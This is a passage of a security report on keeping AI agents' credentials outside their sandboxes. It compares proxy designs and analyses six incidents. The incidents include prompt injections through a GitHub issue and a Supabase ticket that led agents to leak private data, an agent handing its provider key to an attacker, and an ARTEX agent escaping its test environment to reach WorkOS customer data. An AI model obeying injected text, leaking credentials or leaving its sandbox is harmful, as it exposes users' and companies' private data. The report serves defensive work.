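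In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, the agent's environment starts with a placeholder for each credential, and a proxy swaps in the real value when a request contains the placeholder, according to NVIDIA's *Manage providers*. A separate program, the gateway, holds the real values. The substitution works only for services that the developer has declared as web APIs, because the proxy passes other permitted connections through without inspecting them, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. A service that the developer forgot to declare would therefore receive the placeholder and presumably reject it, so the request would fail without exposing the credential.

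An OpenShell rule names a destination, a port and the programs that may connect. It can also list permitted methods and paths. For example, a rule might let only `git` reach the code host. This stops an unfamiliar program that arrives with a package from reaching the host, but a hijacked agent can still run `git`. A malicious package may be able to run `git` too, unless the sandbox also checks which program started it.

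OpenShell can also create its credential record from a key it finds in the user's terminal. This saves a step and moves the key out of the sandbox, but it doesn't reduce the key's permissions.

A proxy can also keep the model-provider key, which a harness needs on every turn, outside the sandbox. In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for setting up agents in OpenShell, the agent sends its model requests to a local address, `inference.local`. OpenShell adds the provider's key on the host machine, as NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* describes, so the harness can run inside the sandbox without holding the key.

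MiniScope, which also solves for the smallest set of scopes, gives the agent a session token to attach to every tool call. If a call passes the scope check, MiniScope replaces the session token with the user's real credential. Zhu and colleagues don't give the agent the credential even after the user approves a plan, because a malicious agent could submit a harmless plan, collect the credential and then carry out a different plan. The session token could still be stolen, but it would be much less useful to a thief than the real credentials, because every call must pass MiniScope's check and the session's temporary permissions expire when the session ends.

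Anthropic's hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, can use Cloudflare's proxy when the customer runs the agents' sandboxes on Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's announcement of 19 May 2026, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Outbound worker proxy for agent egress*, the customer chooses which services each sandbox can reach, and the proxy adds the secrets outside the sandbox.

| Design | Where the real secret is | What the agent holds | How the design handles encrypted traffic | What decides |
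|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's sandboxes | The handler's environment | Nothing, or a dummy value | Decrypts it with an authority made for that sandbox | Host lists, then the customer's code |
| OpenShell | The gateway | A placeholder | Decrypts it for declared web APIs and passes the rest through | Destination and program, optionally method and path |
| MiniScope | Its credential store | A session token | Checks each tool call before forwarding it | The scopes that the user approved |
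| Claude Managed Agents on Cloudflare | Cloudflare's proxy | Nothing | As in Cloudflare's sandboxes | The customer's rules for each sandbox |

Placeholders satisfy the many client libraries that refuse to start without a key. Cloudflare also lets the sandbox send a dummy value if a library requires one. But placeholders need two restrictions that a fixed header for one host doesn't. If the proxy replaced placeholders in requests to any allowed destination, an attacker who controlled one of those destinations could have the agent send the placeholder there and receive the real secret. If the proxy replaced placeholders in request bodies, the agent could write one into a public comment and the proxy would publish the secret. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes a version that avoids both problems by replacing placeholders only in header values and only for the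 domains that a rule names.

### Theft and misuse with a proxy

A proxy keeps the credential outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't steal it from there. The agent can still misuse the credential by sending a harmful request, because the proxy will add the credential to any request its rule permits.

Let $R(c)$ be the reach of the credential $c$ that the proxy holds, and $Q$ the set of resource-action pairs for which the proxy's rule adds it. The agent can then use

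$$R(c) \cap Q.$$

If the rule covers every request to the service, $Q$ contains all of $R(c)$ and the proxy doesn't reduce the agent's reach at all. The running example shows how the token and the rule interact:

| Token in the proxy | The proxy adds it to | Pairs the agent can use | Pairs lost if someone breaks into the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 repositories | Any request to the code host | 80 | 80 |
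| All 40 repositories | Requests for repository 12 | 2 | 80 |
| Repository 12 only | Any request to the code host | 2 | 2 |

The second and third rows protect equally well against a hijacked agent. The third is better overall because the limit is in the token, so it still applies if someone steals the token from the proxy or the developer makes a mistake in the rule. The second is the best option when the service doesn't issue narrow tokens.

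An attacker who controls a command in the sandbox can still use the proxy, but only while the sandbox runs. That is a large improvement over a stolen token for a coding agent whose sandbox lasts an hour, but a smaller one for an agent that runs all year.

### Secrets that come back in the response

Everything the service returns goes back into the sandbox. If the response includes the credential, the command can read it despite the proxy. HTTP's TRACE method, for example, returns the request as the server received it. Servers are supposed to leave credentials out of that reply, and many disable the method, but debugging pages and detailed error messages can also repeat a request's headers. A rule that lists the permitted methods and paths blocks most of these responses.

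The proxy can also search each response for the secrets it holds and remove them. Like masking a command's output, this misses secrets that appear in another encoding. It also misses credentials that the service creates at the agent's request, such as a key for deploying software. Developers can handle that case by blocking requests that create credentials.

Logs keep copies of response bodies too. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that stores model providers' keys and passes requests from a company's applications to those providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers have seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into a response body, so a gateway that logs bodies may store the token as well. No proxy had added that token, so the agent must already have been able to read it. The example still shows why a proxy's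 operator should log a request's method, path and result but leave out the headers and bodies.

### Allowed hosts that accept uploads to another account

A list of allowed hosts restricts which companies an agent can send data to, but not which accounts. An attacker who uses the same model provider as the developer can use hidden text to instruct the agent to upload private files to that provider with the attacker's API key. If the agent complies, the upload is allowed because the provider is on the list, and the files end up in the attacker's account without anyone using the developer's key.

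A proxy can stop this by replacing whatever credential the agent sends. Vercel's sandbox firewall, for instance, adds or replaces the headers that the customer specifies, so a request with the attacker's key would leave with the customer's key, and the upload would go to the customer's account. The customer's rules must cover every header that the service accepts as a credential. If the service accepts two and the rules cover only one, the attacker can use the other.

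Vercel also lets customers limit the added credential to requests that match a pattern. This narrows the use of the customer's key, but a request that doesn't match may still leave the sandbox carrying the attacker's key, so the developer also needs a rule about which requests may leave at all.

Replacing the credential doesn't stop an agent from leaking private data if it can publish to outsiders from the developer's own account. In one incident that Ganesan lists, a crafted pull-request title hijacked coding agents in automated builds, and they leaked repository secrets through the code host. The build needed the code host, so a list of allowed hosts would have included it. A proxy would have kept those secrets out of the agents' environment, but the agents could still have leaked private source code by the same route. To prevent that, the developer has to either limit the paths the agent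 can write to or keep private data away from the agent.

### Clients that sign their own requests

A proxy can replace a secret only if the secret appears in the request. Amazon's cloud service uses a scheme in which it doesn't. The client derives a signing key $k$ from its secret key and sends only a signature,

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{summary of the request}).$$

If the client signs a request with a placeholder instead of the secret key, the signature is wrong, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. Changing the signed parts of a correctly signed request would also invalidate its signature.

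The proxy therefore has to sign the request again. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a tool called iam-agent-proxy that gives the agent a fake access key. The agent's software signs requests with the fake key as usual. The proxy validates that signature, signs the request with the real credential and logs which cloud permission the request uses. This works well for one provider, but the proxy needs separate code for each signing scheme.

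Some legacy applications can't use this method at all because they have to read a working key from a file or the environment. Some libraries check a key's format before sending anything, so the placeholder has to imitate that format. Database connections are a more common problem. Cloudflare's handlers process only web traffic on ports 80 and 443, but PostgreSQL uses its own protocol on another port. In the running example, a web proxy could hold the code-hosting token but not the database password. If a later task needs the database, the developer could use a proxy that understands the database's protocol, or keep the password in a tool server outside the sandbox and let the agent call that server. If neither is practical, the password has to go into the sandbox, and it should belong to a database user with very few permissions.

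### One store of many keys

Moving secrets out of many sandboxes often means collecting them in one place. A company-wide gateway may hold every team's model-provider keys, and such gateways have drawn attackers' attention.

In November 2026, Amazon reported on attackers who ran campaigns with ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, the company's network of decoy sensors, captured requests from these agents between 3 October and 5 November, including their working records of the campaigns. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole keys for AI models on a large scale and used them to pay for the model requests that powered further theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the records named hundreds of targets, including tools for building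 AI applications and gateways such as LiteLLM and One API.

Those records are unusually direct evidence of what the attackers wanted, but weaker evidence of how often they succeeded, since Amazon stressed that a named target was not necessarily breached. The records also cover only the agents that happened to contact a decoy.

A later Amazon study supports the same conclusion. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). The attempts were against decoys, so they measure attackers' interest, not damage. Amazon attributes the interest partly to the cloud credentials that gateways and MCP servers may hold. In one case, what was probably an autonomous agent found a tool for obtaining cloud credentials on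 a decoy MCP server and tried the credentials in under ten seconds. An operator who discovers a break-in the next morning is very unlikely to revoke the keys before someone uses them.

Gateways also have ordinary software flaws. Researchers at the security company Check Point found two critical ones in LiteLLM, and its developers have since fixed both. One let the least privileged user take over the gateway. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the provider keys, as Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports. This second attack worked because the gateway still attached real keys to the redirected requests.

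In October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM that searched the gateway's database for provider credentials, among many other secrets. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces the break-in to the project's own experimental agent platform, whose master key had been public since May. The platform opened pull requests with the organisation owner's GitHub token, which had not been limited to a narrower scope. An attacker who reached the platform and extracted the token could therefore access all of LiteLLM's repositories. Keeping the token outside the agent's sandbox would not have protected it from an attacker who could already reach the program that held it.

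Even with these risks, a proxy is no worse than leaving keys in the sandbox, because it doesn't install packages or follow instructions from web pages and so runs much less untrusted code. The danger comes mainly from gateways that many people share and anyone on the internet can reach. A small proxy avoids both problems if it serves one sandbox, accepts connections only from that sandbox and holds only the credentials for its task. A company that needs a shared gateway can at least store narrow, short-lived tokens there instead of administrators' keys.

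### Keys that never leave the hardware

Even a well-run proxy holds secrets that someone can copy. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator design has no copyable secret. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a private key stored on their device. An ordinary passkey requires a person to touch or unlock the device for each login, which an agent working alone can't do.

The authenticator is a program that runs outside the agent's sandbox and uses a security chip. The chip creates a separate private key for each service, and signs with it but never releases it. To set up access:

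1. The harness asks the service to register a new key.
2. The chip creates the key pair and produces proof of how the hardware protects it.
3. The authenticator shows the user a mandate in plain language. It lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
4. The user signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, and the service stores the public key.

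When the agent later needs access, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, it sends a summary to the user's phone, and the user's approval covers only that action. The chip then signs the service's challenge. The service verifies the signature and the mandate and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the key.

The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which service the signature is for. If hidden text sends an agent to an imitation of the code host, the agent has no key for that address. Each signature also includes a counter, and if the counter hasn't increased since the last signature, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

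Ganesan has not built the full system or tested any part of it, so there are no results on its security, speed or ease of use. Ganesan judged from incident reports that the design would have blocked three of five known incidents and contained the other two, assuming that the services involved had supported it.

The design has some weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator checks whether it launched the program, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. A hijacked agent can still do anything the mandate permits without approval. Services also have to accept the new keys. For those that don't, Ganesan suggests that the authenticator get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model, which is in effect a credential proxy. Until services accept keys like these, a proxy with a narrow token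 is more practical.

### The running example behind a proxy

The developer puts the token for repository 12 and the model-provider key into a proxy, and runs both the harness and its commands in the sandbox. The proxy adds the token only to Git requests for repository 12 and the provider key only to model requests, replacing any credentials the agent supplies. It refuses all other requests except downloads of packages that the tests need.

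| | Pairs usable from the sandbox | Secrets a thief could copy from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Both credentials in the sandbox | 3 | Code-hosting token and model-provider key |
| Both credentials in the proxy | 3 | None |

The same three pairs stay usable, so a hijacked model can still push a backdoor to repository 12 or run up a bill with the model provider. But a malicious package can't steal a secret if the developer has removed every other copy from the sandbox and neither service returns a credential in its responses.

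A break-in at the proxy would expose those three pairs. If the developer had moved the five original credentials into the proxy without narrowing them, the agent's commands would be just as free of secrets, but the same break-in would expose all 91 pairs.

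## Incidents and what narrower credentials would have changed

The agent in the running example is invented, so this section uses published incidents as a rougher test with real credentials. Each of the six cases covers which credential the attacker used, what it gave access to, how long it worked, what happened, and which control would have reduced the harm. The conclusions about controls are this report's analysis, except where the text attributes them to a source.

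Two of the cases are demonstrations in which security companies hijacked an agent on test data. The other four are real attacks. In one, the attacker got the key from an AI agent, and in another, from the company behind a chatbot. The last two involve ordinary developer accounts and build systems, but agents often hold the same kinds of token.

These six cases can't show how often narrow credentials help, because they leave out the attacks that narrow credentials stopped. When a service refuses a hijacked agent's request, the refusal usually goes into an unpublished log. The cases can show which limits would have blocked the attackers' requests.

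### Hijacked agents that could read too much

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs hijacked an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and one public repository, which contained a simple Pacman game. Anyone could open an issue on the public one. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue that contained instructions for an agent.
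2. The user asked the agent, which ran on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and read the private repositories.
4. It opened a pull request in the public repository containing what it had found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

According to Ganesan, the agent held one token that covered every repository the user could access. The attack needed only one session. By default, Claude Desktop, the application that ran the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

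The user's request concerned one public repository. With a token for that repository alone, the agent would have had nothing private to read, and GitHub would have refused the calls in step 3. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program checks the owner and repository named in each call and stops the agent if it switches to another.

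The rule is more convenient for a developer who moves between 40 repositories, because one token works for all of them. But the token still gives access to all 40, so the rule fails if the agent has a shell and can find the token. Invariant Labs develops the program that enforces the rule, so the company has an interest in presenting plain tokens as insufficient.

Neither limit would help if the user asked the agent to answer a public issue with information from a private repository. The agent would then need access to both, so preventing a leak would require a rule about how data flows between them.

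Another security company, General Analysis, demonstrated a similar leak with the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers. A developer asked an agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contained instructions from an attacker. The agent copied private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls this a "lethal trifecta" attack, in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to potentially malicious instructions and can send data out. In this case, a single MCP server provided all three.

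Supabase databases can restrict which rows each user may see through rules called row-level security, but the agent used a database role, `service_role`, that is exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions can be true, since the rules still applied to ordinary users. In September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

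Listing tickets requires only read access to the tickets. The table compares what the attacker's instructions could have achieved under four roles, assuming that the agent had no other tools:

| Database role | Can the agent read other private tables? | Can it write into the ticket? | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| `service_role` | Yes | Yes | The whole database |
| Read-only, all tables | Yes | No | Nothing through the ticket |
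| Read and write, tickets only | No | Yes | Other customers' tickets |
| Read-only, tickets only | No | No | Nothing through the ticket |

Supabase offers a read-only mode but warns that prompt injection remains the main concern in that mode. As the second row shows, the agent can still read every private table, so the data could leak if the developer attaches a mail tool. The fourth role would limit that leak to the tickets.

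Supabase had also tried to make the model resist the attack by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands and experimenting with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase's main advice now is to keep agents away from production data and give them development databases or anonymised copies. That works well for building an application, but not for a support agent, which has to read real tickets.

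At the time, Supabase had planned but not yet released API tokens with permissions for individual tools and data. Developers could already limit the server to one project and turn off groups of tools.

### Stolen tokens for integrations and builds

Drift is a chatbot made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Cloudflare used it to let visitors to its website get in touch, and connected it to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer support cases. An attacker broke into Salesloft's systems, stole the OAuth credentials that Drift used for Salesforce, and used them in August 2025 to get into customers' Salesforce accounts. Nobody had to hijack the chatbot. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what happened next from its logs:

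| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker logs in with the stolen credential and lists the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 13–14 | The attacker studies the structure of the support cases and counts the accounts, contacts and users |
| 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| 17 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
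| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The credential worked for about a week after the attacker first used it on Cloudflare's account. The wider campaign hit hundreds of companies between 8 and 18 August, according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attacker also used generative AI to navigate the victims' systems and identify valuable database tables.

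The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, because customers sometimes paste keys and logs into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use, but any count of what the Drift credential exposed should include them.

Cloudflare recommends giving each integration the minimum access it needs, restricting the network addresses that can use it, and replacing its secrets often. The timeline gives some idea of how much each measure might have helped.

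Narrower permissions would probably have helped the most. A chatbot that passes messages to a support team may need to create a case and look up a customer, but it probably doesn't need to export every case. If the chatbot had lacked permission for bulk exports, the attacker would have had to read the cases in smaller batches, which is slower and easier to notice. Removing its access to old cases would have left the attacker little to take.

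An address restriction could have stopped the attack on Cloudflare at the first login. The attacker connected from machines at two hosting companies, and a rule that allowed connections only from Salesloft's servers would presumably have blocked them. The attacker might then have worked from inside Salesloft's systems, which would have been harder but perhaps still possible.

Replacing the credential more often is less certain to help. Cloudflare now issues new secrets to its integrations every week, but this attacker needed less than five days. A one-hour token would have interrupted the slow reconnaissance, unless the attacker also had a refresh token. An attacker who already knew Salesforce well could still have finished the three-minute export within the hour.

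In a more recent case, the stolen token belonged to an automated build and deployment system. The attackers used ARTEX, the system of penetration-testing agents that Amazon also recorded in key thefts from AI gateways. Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) warns that such tools enable effective attacks on exposed infrastructure. The case details come second-hand from Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

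The attackers had an account-level Cloudflare API token without address restrictions or rate limits. Within an hour, they made about 400 requests for database dumps, which are copies of a database's contents. Cloudflare did not confirm whether any of the requests returned data. The attackers also created Workers, which are programs that run on Cloudflare's network, and tried to keep their access. The Columbus Post doesn't say how long the token remained valid.

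A rate limit would have reduced the number of requests, but one successful dump can contain an entire database. An address restriction would have stopped the attackers from using the token anywhere except the compromised build system. Removing permission to dump databases would have blocked all 400 requests, and a system that only publishes code seldom needs that permission.

The attackers could still have created Workers with that narrower token, because a deployment system needs permission to publish them. If the token also let them connect a new Worker to the databases, they might have reached the same data. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict which existing Workers the token can update and which databases those Workers can use.

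The third theft affected many more accounts. On 10 November 2026, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials began adding malicious code to repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports figures from the security company Aikido, which named the campaign wfx-loot. The attacker used 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, which averages

$$61{,}764 / 4{,}837 \approx 12.8$$

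repositories per account. Of the pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account didn't own but could write to as a collaborator or a member of an organisation. The malicious code ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent the attacker secrets from automated builds, along with cloud credentials. It also looked for tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The campaign shows the risk of giving an agent a token with GitHub's broad `repo` scope. If each stolen token had covered only one repository, the same 4,837 accounts would have exposed at most 4,837 repositories, about 8% of the actual number. This assumes one token per account, but developers who work on several projects would need several. If they kept them all on the same machine, malware there could steal every one.

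The attacker delivered the code by changing an existing build workflow, adding a new one, or attaching it to the installation of JavaScript packages. An attacker generally can't change or add workflows with an OAuth token that lacks GitHub's separate `workflow` scope. The package installation method would still work with ordinary write access if a build installs packages from the changed code.

The malicious code also forged passing status checks to get around branch protection, which blocks changes until they meet set conditions. An agent that proposes a fix doesn't need permission to report that its own tests have passed. If its token lacks that permission, someone who steals the token can't use it to forge a passing check.

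Keeping secrets away from builds that don't need them would have reduced the damage in the repositories where the code ran. Ganesan lists an earlier case from 2025 in which malicious versions of the build tool Nx took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The Nx malware also ran the AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for more secrets.

Replacing the stolen tokens doesn't necessarily end the attacker's access. The wfx-loot code created long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud and changed a cloud role so that any Amazon account could use it. It also added credentials to applications on Microsoft's Azure so that the compromised repository could still log in after the owner replaced every token. Short token lifetimes don't undo these changes, so a cloud credential that can't create keys or edit access rules is better protection.

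Attackers can do all this quickly. The wfx-loot attacker reversed each change within a minute and then deleted the build's logs. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports a case described by Microsoft in which an ARTEX agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. At that speed, revoking a credential after an alert may be too late, whereas a narrow permission applies from the first request.

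### A stolen key whose permissions were already right

Sometimes the attacker wants exactly what the agent is supposed to do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, described a theft of this kind from one of its own researchers (METR, 2026).

In March 2026, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine and managing them through a web application. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned off the check and left the application open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its model-provider key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added a login key to the machine to get back in later.

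Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR lost no money directly because the provider had given it the credits for free. One reason nobody noticed sooner was that no bill arrived. METR was also used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from its own experiments, and not everyone could see rate-limited requests on its usage dashboard.

The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps separate credentials for unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards and models' hidden reasoning, and this researcher had none of those. Least privilege therefore reduced the possible harm by keeping METR's most sensitive access out of the thief's reach. But no narrower set of permissions would have prevented the loss that occurred, because the thief needed only to send requests to public models, which the agents also had to do.

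A spending limit would have helped, but METR says this kind of key did not support one at the time. It has since added spending alerts where possible. A separate key for these agents might have made the theft easier to spot, because unusual traffic would not have been mixed in with the rest of METR's work.

A credential proxy would have prevented the agent from revealing the key, but it might not have saved many credits on its own, because the attacker had access to the machine and could have sent requests through the proxy for as long as the machine ran. METR could have found the source of the traffic more easily, but only after noticing the traffic.

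The proxy could also enforce the spending limit that the provider didn't offer. With an invented limit of 500 dollars a day, three weeks of theft would have cost at most

$$21 \times 500 = 10{,}500$$

dollars, less than 2% of the actual figure. A researcher who runs large experiments might need a higher limit, which would also let a thief spend more. The limit has to be in the proxy and outside the attacker's control, since someone with access to the agents' machine could change a limit stored there.

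Some stolen model keys give broader access than METR's. In a lab test of Claude Code covered by Help Net Security, Darktrace researchers used a stolen key to leave instructions for the agent in the platform's memory stores. The agent carried out nine jobs and sent a 1 GB file out through the provider's own file service. If the key had lacked access to the memory stores, the researchers could not have left instructions there. The test started from a developer's machine that was already compromised, and Darktrace had not seen attackers use the method.

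METR's second incident, in May 2026, shows how a limit on data can fail. A public website let visitors run read-only database queries, which covered only public data by default. A bug also let them query unpublished data, and the database contained some sensitive model outputs by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

Read-only access could not have prevented this leak, because the leak required only reading data. Limiting access to public data was the right restriction, but it depended on the software being correct and on METR putting each record in the right database. METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data.

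### A breach without an attacker

An agent breached the software company WorkOS although nobody intended an attack. A security researcher was using ARTEX to run cybersecurity benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. It got into an internal sales application at WorkOS and retrieved customer data, according to Help Net Security. The researcher deleted the data and did not share it further.

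WorkOS acknowledged security failings of its own, including that it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests. It then blocked access from the internet to all its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. The block suggests that the application was too easy to reach from outside. If so, a narrower token in the researcher's test environment would have made no difference, and a sandbox that allowed connections only to the test targets would have helped much more.

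It is unclear whether the agent used a credential, so the case doesn't show what a narrower one would have changed. Limits on an agent's tokens don't protect services it can reach without a token.

### The six cases compared

In the last column, "analysis" marks a judgement based on the facts of the case, and a name marks a recommendation from that source.

| Case | Credential | What it reached | How long it worked | What happened | What would have reduced the harm |
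|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP demonstration, 2025 | The user's GitHub token | Every repository the user could reach | One session | The agent published private data in a pull request | Access only to the repositories needed (Invariant Labs) |
| Supabase MCP demonstration, 2025 | The database role `service_role` | The whole database | One session | The agent copied private data into a support ticket | Read-only access to the tickets (analysis); no production data (Supabase) |
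| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | The chatbot's OAuth credential for Salesforce | Support cases, including 104 API tokens, and other customer records | About a week | The attacker exported the text of the support cases | Least privilege and address restrictions (Cloudflare); no bulk exports (analysis) |
| Build system's Cloudflare token, 2026 | Account-level API token | Database dumps and the creation of Workers | Not reported | About 400 dump requests in an hour, success unconfirmed | No permission to dump databases (analysis) |
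| wfx-loot, 2026 | Stolen GitHub credentials | About 13 repositories per account on average | Not reported | Malicious code stole secrets in more than 1,800 repositories | Tokens for single repositories, without permission to change workflows (analysis) |
| METR, 2026 | Model-provider key | Public models only | Three weeks | The attacker used credits worth about 600,000 dollars | A spending limit in a proxy; narrower permissions would not have helped (analysis) |
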